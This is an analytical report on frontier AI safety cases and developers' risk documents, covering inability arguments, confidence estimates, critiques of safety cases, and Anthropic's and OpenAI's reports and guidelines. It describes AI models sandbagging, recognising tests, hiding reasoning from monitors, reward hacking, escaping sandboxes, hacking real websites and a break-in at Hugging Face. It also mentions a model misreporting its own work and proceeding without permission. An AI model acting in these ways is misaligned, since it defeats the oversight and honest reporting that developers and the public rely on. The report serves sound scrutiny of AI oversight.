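A low score may mean the model lacks the skill, or that the testers failed to bring it out. For the most demanding risk models, they therefore try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build software that lets it act as an agent, and fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of solved exercises. They stop when they see no more avoidable failures and extra effort brings little improvement. They should test the model as an independent agent as well as a chat assistant, because a skilled attacker could build an agent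 that achieves more than a person could by typing questions to the assistant.

The model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models very unlikely to be able to do this. They recommend fine-tuning as a check, since a model would probably need a sudden jump in ability to resist it. Fine-tuning can still miss a skill if the examples are poor, and a hostile government may have better examples than the developer.

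Suppose novices with the model solve 18 per cent of the exercises on finding flaws. This is well below the apprentices' 40 per cent, so the model does not give novices an apprentice's skill at finding flaws. If the scores for exploiting flaws are also low, and the exercises represent real attacks, this risk model is not a serious concern. If the same is true of every other risk model, and the developer has left none out, conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk. The test score directly supports only the claim about novices' skill at finding flaws. The later conclusions also depend on judgements about whether the exercises represent real attacks and whether the list of risk models is complete.

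The developer cannot test for novel attacks, since nobody knows what they will look like. Instead it promises to monitor for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears and take the model offline if necessary. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a version with deadlines of one day to detect an attack, five to revise the case and one to shut the model down. A fast attack could do its damage within those seven days. Shutting down a product is also expensive, so a reader has reason to doubt that the developer would act as quickly as it promised.

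### Why inability arguments weaken as models improve

The developer in the example has a safety margin of 22 percentage points. If novices score 35 per cent with its next model, the margin shrinks to five points, which must cover any improvements after release. If they score 45 per cent, the claim fails and the developer must rely on another argument, most likely one based on safeguards.

Making a model more useful to customers brings closer the point at which its developer can no longer argue that it lacks dangerous abilities. Programmers will pay for a model that finds flaws in their code, and attackers can use much the same skill. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case noticed that the company was working to build many of the abilities that could invalidate its own argument. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but poorly suited to very capable systems.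 They expect that AI able to automate half of a major economy's cognitive work, measured by value, would also have some dangerous abilities.

In cybersecurity, the argument that a model is incapable of a serious attack has become much weaker. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no release of a language model had led to novel cyberattacks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and breaching a real company's defences is much stronger evidence of ability than a good score on practice exercises. A novice might not be able to do the same with a public version of the model, because it might refuse to help, but refusal is a safeguard and not evidence of inability. OpenAI could not credibly argue that the models behind those agents were incapable of a serious attack, so any case for releasing them would depend on whether the safeguards work.

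### How confident can a reader be in the whole case?

Barrett and colleagues explain confidence in a safety case by comparing it to confidence in a weather forecast. A forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20. That 95 per cent success rate measures how far to trust the forecaster. Confidence in a safety case similarly measures how far to trust its argument, and it is separate from any probability of harm stated in the top claim.

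Confidence falls quickly as an argument gets longer. Suppose the top claim depends on five subclaims, all of which must be true, and the developer is 95 per cent confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the developer has to multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The developer can therefore be only about 77 per cent confident that all five are true. Barrett and colleagues did the same calculation for the seven-day promise about novel attacks, which rests on seven judgements. To be 95 per cent confident in the promise, a developer would need to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each judgement. With lower confidence levels, including 60 per cent that monitoring would detect every novel attack within a day, confidence in the promise was only 20 per cent. The promise is also a small part of a full safety case.

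The assumption that subclaims are independent is often a poor one. The same team and budget may support both monitoring and the emergency shutdown, so one shortage could weaken both. In the example with five subclaims, overall confidence would rise to 95 per cent if all the doubts had a single cause and the subclaims held or failed together. If no two subclaims could fail together, their 5 per cent doubts would add up to 25 per cent, leaving 75 per cent. The true figure lies between these two, and a cautious reader would use the lower one.

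A total of 77 per cent leaves a 23 per cent chance that the safety argument is unsound. This is different from the chance of disaster, because the model may still be harmless even if a subclaim is false. The calculation also penalises thorough developers, because stating an extra assumption lowers the total even if the argument already depended on it. Adding a second, separate argument for the same conclusion can help a great deal. If each argument has a 77 per cent chance of being sound and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is only about 5 per cent.

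Doubt about a safety case's argument can matter more than the risk stated in its claim. A safety case might claim that a model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people. A reader who is 95 per cent confident in the argument, and who thinks the chance would be one in a thousand if the argument is wrong, would put the overall chance at about one in 20,000, which is 500 times the stated limit. A developer that claims a very small risk therefore needs a correspondingly strong argument.

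The figures for individual subclaims usually come from expert judgement. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models in place of the experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate. They concluded that confidence is hard to quantify credibly, although trying to do so can improve a safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* is more sceptical, finding little evidence that any technique gives trustworthy results in practice. It criticises the techniques' inventors for usually presenting one example with a plausible answer instead of running a controlled experiment. The numbers may be more useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with doubts that are likely to prove justified, would do the most damage to the argument and take little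 effort to check.

### Does writing a safety case bias the people involved?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Her first objection in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) is confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In the cyber example, a team that expects its model to be harmless might choose very hard exercises without realising it and take the low scores as confirmation. The bias can also spread to the regulator, who may adopt the developer's view of what could go wrong and miss whatever the developer missed.

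In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, the engineers who assess civil aircraft do not suffer from it "in spades". In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a participant reported that some companies present the same arguments about the same equipment whether or not the rules call for a safety case. Both replies rest on personal experience. They suggest that other methods share the problem, but that would not make a safety case more reliable. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias.

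Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They add that people could ask of any safety activity whether it works and justifies its cost.

The usual remedy for a one-sided safety case is to have someone else challenge it. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm if the prosecutor is capable. They recommend challenges first from people inside the company and then from outsiders, and cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that outside experts write a "risk case", a full argument that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors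 of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

The courtroom comparison also assumes that both sides have similar resources. The six people who reviewed the Google DeepMind case each worked about one day a week for three months and had little contact with the company. They still found serious weaknesses, which supports outside review, but they could not inspect the company's unpublished engineering documents.

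### The Nimrod Review and "paper safety"

The Nimrod aircraft that the Royal Air Force lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case. Haddon-Cave's 2009 review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found it was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* calls the wider failing a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little of it making the system safe.

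Haddon-Cave proposed the risk case to make operators concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He did not conclude that they should stop justifying the safety of their equipment. Defenders of safety cases can fairly say that the Nimrod case was a bad example of the method. But a regulator still has to tell good examples from bad ones, and a long, well-organised document can look convincing while missing the main danger.

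In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. A developer can now use AI to generate a coherent document that nobody in the company fully understands, and pressure to release quickly leaves less time for scrutiny. The group proposes that the person who approves a release should also sign a statement of what they understand, backed by evidence that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict how the system will behave. The statement would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The group has designed tests of this kind of understanding but has not yet tried them on anyone.

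### What frontier AI has left out

Feakins and colleagues object that AI has adopted safety cases only in part, mainly because it has left out the engineering behind them. Aerospace engineers test engines, for example against bird strikes, but the argument that an aircraft is safe also depends on design decisions that made failure less likely. An AI developer could document similar decisions, such as removing material about weapons from the training data. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, because it is false in other industries. The complaint is more accurate for frontier AI.

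In established practice, engineers keep a log of hazards, remove those they can and reduce the rest. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues sketch how this could work for a model's knowledge of weapons. The training data is too large for the developer to remove all of this knowledge, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds a second safeguard, and the responsible person decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Feakins and colleagues also question definitions of catastrophe that begin at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. A developer using such a definition could ignore the psychological harm done by a chatbot that flatters its users.

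British regulators require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In one respect this is stricter than a fixed limit, because a developer whose model was already below the limit would still have to add a cheap and effective safeguard. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the principle also helps with existential risks, whose severity can appear infinite. This is less convincing, because if the harm were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate and the developer could never stop adding safeguards.

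AI researchers rely heavily on tests because, as Lee and colleagues explain, engineers build an aircraft to a specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A design document therefore cannot show that a model will be unable to exploit a security flaw. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the older quantitative methods may not transfer to AI. Their criticism is strongest for decisions that developers control, such as what data to use and whether to continue training. OpenAI's guidelines on reinforcement learning partly address this criticism, because they apply while a model is still in training.

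The gap also affects companies that build on frontier models, because the developers do not currently supply safety cases to their customers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for machines working beside people. A safety case for the underlying model would help the company make its own, much as a manufacturer needs safety information about the parts it buys.

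## What do developers' own safety documents claim, and on what evidence?

Every few months Anthropic publishes a report on how much risk its models pose and why it considers that risk low. OpenAI's recent documents on safety cases mostly describe how the company decides whether to proceed. Readers can check whether either company's claims are precise enough to be proven wrong and include probabilities, whether outsiders can see the evidence, whether the company reports findings that count against it, and who could have refused approval.

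### What Anthropic has to report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier reports described. Anthropic must describe the models' capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It must also disclose where its practices departed from the previous report, and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

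The policy covers four threats and gives each a threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards:

- Known chemical and biological weapons: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use one.
- New chemical and biological weapons: the model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a weapon as destructive as COVID-19.
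- Misalignment in high-stakes settings: the model has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: the model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

Above each threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. It does not promise to follow these recommendations if others do not. It also concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment.

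Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, places the model above the threshold for known weapons (CB-1) but below the one for new weapons (CB-2), so the company needs a different argument for each. For known weapons, it relies on safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. For new weapons, it mainly argues that the model is not capable enough. The card rates misalignment risk as "low", the same label Anthropic used in its August Risk Report.

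### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report covers an internal model, Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's best released models and which the company does not plan to release. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Anthropic presents its argument about misalignment more formally than its arguments about the other threats.

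Anthropic first separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it has failed to notice. It then divides the unnoticed kind in two. Pervasive misalignment affects so many situations that training or testing would probably reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment appears in situations narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product of three terms:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

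| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's rating | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Readers can assign very different probabilities to these words. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" to mean 70 per cent, the chance that pervasive misalignment exists and safeguards fail to contain it is 0.3 per cent. If another reader takes them to mean 5 and 55 per cent, the chance is 2.25 per cent, more than seven times as high.

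Anthropic bases its judgment that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, the training its current models received, and tests of those models' behavior. It claims only that each kind of evidence makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion only if they do not share a flaw. One possible shared flaw is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test would pass, and earlier models might have passed in the same way.

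Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests, though it lists among its report's limitations that the problem may be more common than it believes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replies that evaluation awareness undermines the tests much more if a model really is dangerously misaligned. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned before testing. If the tests catch 90 per cent of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If the tests catch only 20 per cent because misaligned models usually recognise them, a clean result lowers it only to about 8 per cent.

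Taken together, Anthropic's claims imply that the risk is "very low", but the company rates it "low" because of increased uncertainty. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz agrees with the final rating but notes that Anthropic had little choice, because it separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than any of its parts.

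### The claim that supports most of the others

Much of this argument depends on the models being unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not define "covert", but Anthropic's tests indicate roughly what it means. They measure whether a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, leave things out of the reasoning it does write, and disguise its actions. The models did badly at all three. Anthropic accepts that if the models do have strong covert capabilities, many of its other claims fail too.

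This is an inability argument, and it is unusually hard to test because a model that was good at hiding things might also hide the extent of that ability. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the report's limitations.

Anthropic argues in its report that a model would have to think about sabotage at length to succeed even once, and that monitoring would catch it at least once. This depends on the model's reasoning appearing where monitors can read it. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading during training. If a grader penalises bad intentions in the reasoning, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. The disclosure therefore weakens the evidence that monitoring would catch sabotage, which is one of the report's most important claims.

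Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of past records, which it began after the events at OpenAI. Its monitoring may have improved since, but the late discovery is a reason to doubt any confident claim that Anthropic would catch a model the first time it misbehaved.

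Anthropic's claims about what its models cannot do have narrowed. In Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), one of three key claims was that Claude Opus 4 was not reliable on highly complex tasks. By August 2026, Anthropic's leading claim was only that its models could not do such tasks covertly.

### What "low" leaves out

Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself outside the company. It claims this list is sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees, partly because the list covers intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes such as careless code. He argues that most of the damage in OpenAI's recent failures, which led up to the Hugging Face break-in, was incidental. He also finds it odd that Anthropic does not treat cyberattacks as a separate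 core threat. A "low" rating for misalignment is therefore weak evidence of how often agents will cause smaller or accidental damage.

Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too highly for the tests to distinguish them. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a measure of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Staff surveys are one alternative, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

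The rating for known chemical and biological weapons got worse for a different reason. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and revised its rating retroactively. The earlier rating had assumed that a safeguard was working fully when it was not. A more careful written argument would not have exposed the error, because the company was mistaken about its own systems.

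### What OpenAI asks for before a training run

The documentation that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for covers alignment, containment and monitoring.

The main alignment concern is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as tampering with the test. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends checking training data with both AI agents and people, and penalising models that try to exploit their environment. OpenAI also recommends that developers measure whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that block the run. It advises against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic admitted doing in its August report.

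Containment depends on sandboxes, isolated environments that a model should not be able to leave. OpenAI recommends using partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and find weaknesses before the full run. For monitoring, it recommends using live systems that detect misaligned actions and keeping records that nobody, including the agents, can alter afterwards.

Besides written dissent and senior reviewers' vetoes, the guidelines include ways to make managers take the documentation seriously. According to 卜, developers should use performance reviews to hold the research managers responsible for a run accountable for its safety case and any incident. If a model turns out to be misaligned, the developer should be able to trace where it used the model's output, for instance to grade other models, and remove the effects. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*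 also lists audits, internal transparency and public disclosure after incidents as practices.

A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Help Net Security reported that, under rules OpenAI introduced in August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour. The rules may be enough to limit a slow intrusion, but they would not stop one that finishes within minutes.

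These practices would provide much of the evidence for a safety case, but not the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks even a developer who followed all of them would lack an adequate safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, since a blocked attempt is still evidence about the model.

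OpenAI's November account extends the approach beyond training and describes three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As models gain wider access, OpenAI must rely more on alignment and on controls on the surrounding system.

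This safeguard argument is candid, but one step is difficult. A model that leaves the sandbox loses the protection OpenAI trusts most, so the safety review before that step must show that the model behaves well enough to make up for the loss. OpenAI says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour than before. A reader would need the completed safety case for an actual model to judge whether that evidence is sufficient.

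### Google DeepMind and other developers

Outside reviewers could challenge Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) because it was specific. They used one counter-example, the CrowdStrike outage, to cast doubt on its premise about stealth, whereas no single example could refute a rating of "low".

Google DeepMind's broader policy gives less detail about who decides. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* quotes a 2025 passage that has "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The passage names three councils as examples but does not specify which must agree.

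Outsiders have much less information about some other large developers. The public sees at most a summary of the Model Report that xAI must give the EU AI Office, and Meta, which did not sign the Code of Practice, might not write a Model Report. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety.

### Could outsiders show that a claim is false?

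Some claims in these documents are testable. If Anthropic says a model cannot disguise its actions in a given test, another team with access to the model could repeat the test. The broader claims are harder to check. Anthropic's threshold for misalignment concerns sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Such sabotage might produce no visible event for years, so a year without incidents would be very weak evidence that none had occurred. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and addresses California's statutory definition in separate documents, so a reader cannot assume that "low" refers to the legal threshold.

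In late 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they favoured perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, as a basis for setting these levels. OpenAI published its own models' scores but calculated them with internal code, so others cannot check them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A regulator that adopted this measure would have a precise threshold but would still depend on the developer to report honestly whether a model had passed it.

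Anthropic does report findings that count against it. Besides the classifier gap and the exposed reasoning, it disclosed that it had trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents use sensitive resources. In an earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that its standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models". It also had Claude review the August assessment. The review includes an objection, also raised by Mowshowitz, that a company that knows what its tests measure may end up training its models to do well on them.

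These disclosures make the reports more believable, because a company that wanted only to reassure readers would have left them out, but they do not show that the reports are complete. Mowshowitz came away with a more favourable view of Anthropic, assuming it had not silently omitted the worst.

### Who could have refused?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report promptly after approval. They have to approve it themselves only if a major part of the company's case is that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. The Trust can request an external review but had not done so for the August report. Anthropic must commission one only if the report covers a model above the threshold for automated research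 and the public version omits important information, and people within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions apply. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review.

OpenAI's guidelines let more people stop a training run, although all the named reviewers are senior managers. Mowshowitz would add the board and technical staff. OpenAI writes in the November account that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it is unclear whether the review is required.

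OpenAI has scrapped at least one planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This shows that a bad test result can change a release decision at OpenAI, at least when the fault would also have annoyed customers. Altman described scrapping the model as part of the normal course of business.

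The people who write safety documents sometimes disagree with their companies' decisions. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he resigned in 2026 and said that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough".

### What the wording commits a developer to

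Anthropic rates risk as "very low" or "low" without publishing the boundary between them, although it said when it introduced Risk Reports that they would "quantify risk" (Anthropic 2026). It described the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the label stayed the same although the risk had risen. In June 2026, the company corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had called alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. It changed the summary to "very low". The two labels were meant to mark an important difference, but neither was tied to a number, so a reader of the original card could not have worked out which one was the mistake. Seven weeks after the correction, Anthropic published a Risk Report that raised the rating to "low".

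A rating also applies only to the models and dates it covers. SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in documents for investors that its models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. This does not contradict the August report, which rates the risk from present models. However, someone who read only the report's headline rating would get a calmer picture of the company's expectations than an investor would.

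"Cannot rule out" means that the developer's tests no longer settle whether a model has a dangerous ability. The phrase does not indicate how likely the ability is, so the developer's response is more informative. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model "may" have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines this as an ability that could open up unprecedented new routes to severe harm. The company acted on that possibility by applying its strictest controls to Astra and leaving many of its workloads paused, which was costly.

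In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier threshold for automated research. It concluded that the model had not, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying only on those assessments, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The report gave readers more evidence, but the company still made the judgement itself.

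A developer that calls a measure "precautionary" accepts the burden of acting without conceding that the danger is real. Anthropic used similar language when it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" out of caution. With this wording, the company can be careful and still maintain that its original argument was sound. A sceptical reader might take the added caution as a sign that the argument was weaker than it looked.

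### Thresholds that change between versions

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research several times. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model does not cross the threshold when overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI.

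Suppose that human researchers alone could now sustain only 40 per cent of the past rate of progress, because they have already made the easy discoveries. If AI tools restored the old rate, progress would be two and a half times as fast as without them, but it would not cross the threshold. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress gives less reason to expect it. The reasoning is defensible, but the July version took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August report, so the "low" ratings for automated research in February and August used different definitions.

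Since May, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons has concerned only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that it excludes other ways a model could help someone make such weapons. He expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but he thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when a release is pending.

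In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and into its other policies. The framework tracks a risk only if the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A harm that builds up slowly and can be reversed would not qualify, however many people it affected. For the risks it still tracks, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, but it gives no figure for what is sufficient.

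Both companies publish these changes, and Anthropic includes a changelog in its policy. A patient reader can therefore trace how the standards have changed.

### Why developers stay vague and redact

Anthropic says it avoids specific commitments because the science of testing is immature, methods go out of date quickly, and a fixed list of safeguards may turn out to be the wrong one. Its first policy required a margin between a model's current ability and a dangerous one, equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. In 2024 the company dropped this figure because it could not predict precisely how large the margin should be. OpenAI similarly says it treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

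These difficulties are real, but specific rules also make failures visible. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's ability. It could measure the delay because its policy had set a three-month interval. A promise to make "a strong argument" provides no comparable way to measure a failure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the current version of the policy a plan of action, "not a set of commitments", and says it ultimately depends on trust.

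Immature science is also a weak reason for leaving out probabilities. A developer that is very uncertain can publish a wide range, such as 0.1 to 5 per cent, and readers would learn more from it than from the word "low". The range would reveal no trade secret and would not help an attacker.

The case for redacting evidence is stronger. Anthropic lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons to remove material from a Risk Report. For example, a detailed account of how attackers got past a classifier could help others do the same. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly. It shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the full version, but the company then decided that some information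 was too sensitive to share that widely.

Secrecy about model design is the hardest kind to reconcile with outside scrutiny. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic told employees not to share model architectures with METR's embedded staff because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about its designs. The company said it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers, who dispute its account, had warned inside OpenAI that some possible new designs could make models harder to understand and control. Both companies rely on reading their models' reasoning to detect misbehaviour, so outsiders who cannot learn about a design change may not know whether that safeguard still works.

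## How are benefits claimed and weighed against risks?

Whether a developer should release a model depends on its benefits as well as its risks, even when the risk is rated "low". A reader might accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for a cure for a common cancer, but not for a slightly better chatbot. Yet in developers' safety frameworks, claims about benefits may be only a clause long, while the account of risks runs to many pages.

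### What good do developers claim?

In an October 2025 letter answering a White House request for comments on regulation, OpenAI estimated that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could produce more than 5 per cent in additional GDP growth over three years. The estimate is unusually specific, but it concerns building data centres and power supplies more than using the models. GDP counts construction as output, so part of the gain would come from the spending itself, as it would with a large railway programme.

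Claims about science and health are usually vaguer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes biological and chemical capabilities as both "unlocking discoveries and cures" and making weapons easier to build. To make the benefit claim testable, a developer would have to specify which stage of research its model shortens and by how much. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight more to test in patients. A model that halves the discovery time cuts the total from twelve years to ten, a much smaller gain than "twice as fast" suggests.

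In cybersecurity, developers argue that the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the company's Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The owners of those systems could use the same ability to find and repair the flaws first. This reasoning underlies restricted release, in which a developer gives the full capability only to selected users. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

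The value of such a head start depends on how quickly defenders use it. If they have the model for three months before attackers get something equivalent, but need six months to repair the flaws it finds, attackers will have three months to exploit those that remain. A developer that wants credit for helping defenders should therefore report how many flaws defenders have repaired, as well as how many the model found.

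Makers of self-driving cars claim that their vehicles have fewer accidents than human drivers. This is easier to check than most benefit claims, because human drivers have a known accident rate and crashes leave records.

Anthropic makes the more unusual claim that the world is safer if a careful developer stays at the frontier. It argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and serve the public. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

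The argument that a careful developer improves safety by staying at the frontier has three premises. The developer must be more careful than its rivals, its position at the frontier must make other companies or governments behave more safely, and this benefit must outweigh any harm it does by speeding up the race. Evidence for the second premise could include rivals adopting its safeguards, or safety research that only a company with a frontier model could have done. The third is harder to test, because nobody can observe how fast rivals would have moved without the developer. Any developer that believes itself careful could also use the argument to defend almost any release.

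### Whose benefit, and compared with what?

The same product can benefit users, society and the developer in different ways. Suppose a business pays $30,000 a year for a model that cuts its other costs by $100,000. The business gains $70,000 and the developer receives $30,000, so the total benefit is $100,000 before the developer's costs. A submission that added the developer's revenue to the customer's full $100,000 saving would count the $30,000 twice. Society may gain more than this, for example if the business makes a discovery that others can use, or less if the saving comes from dismissing workers who cannot find other jobs.

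A reader also has to ask what would happen without the release. Some AI would usually still be available, such as the previous model, the same model six months later, or a version restricted to hospitals or security teams. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a model brings a cure forward by one year, the release saves at most about 100,000 lives. People the cure saves after that year should not be counted, because they would have received it anyway.

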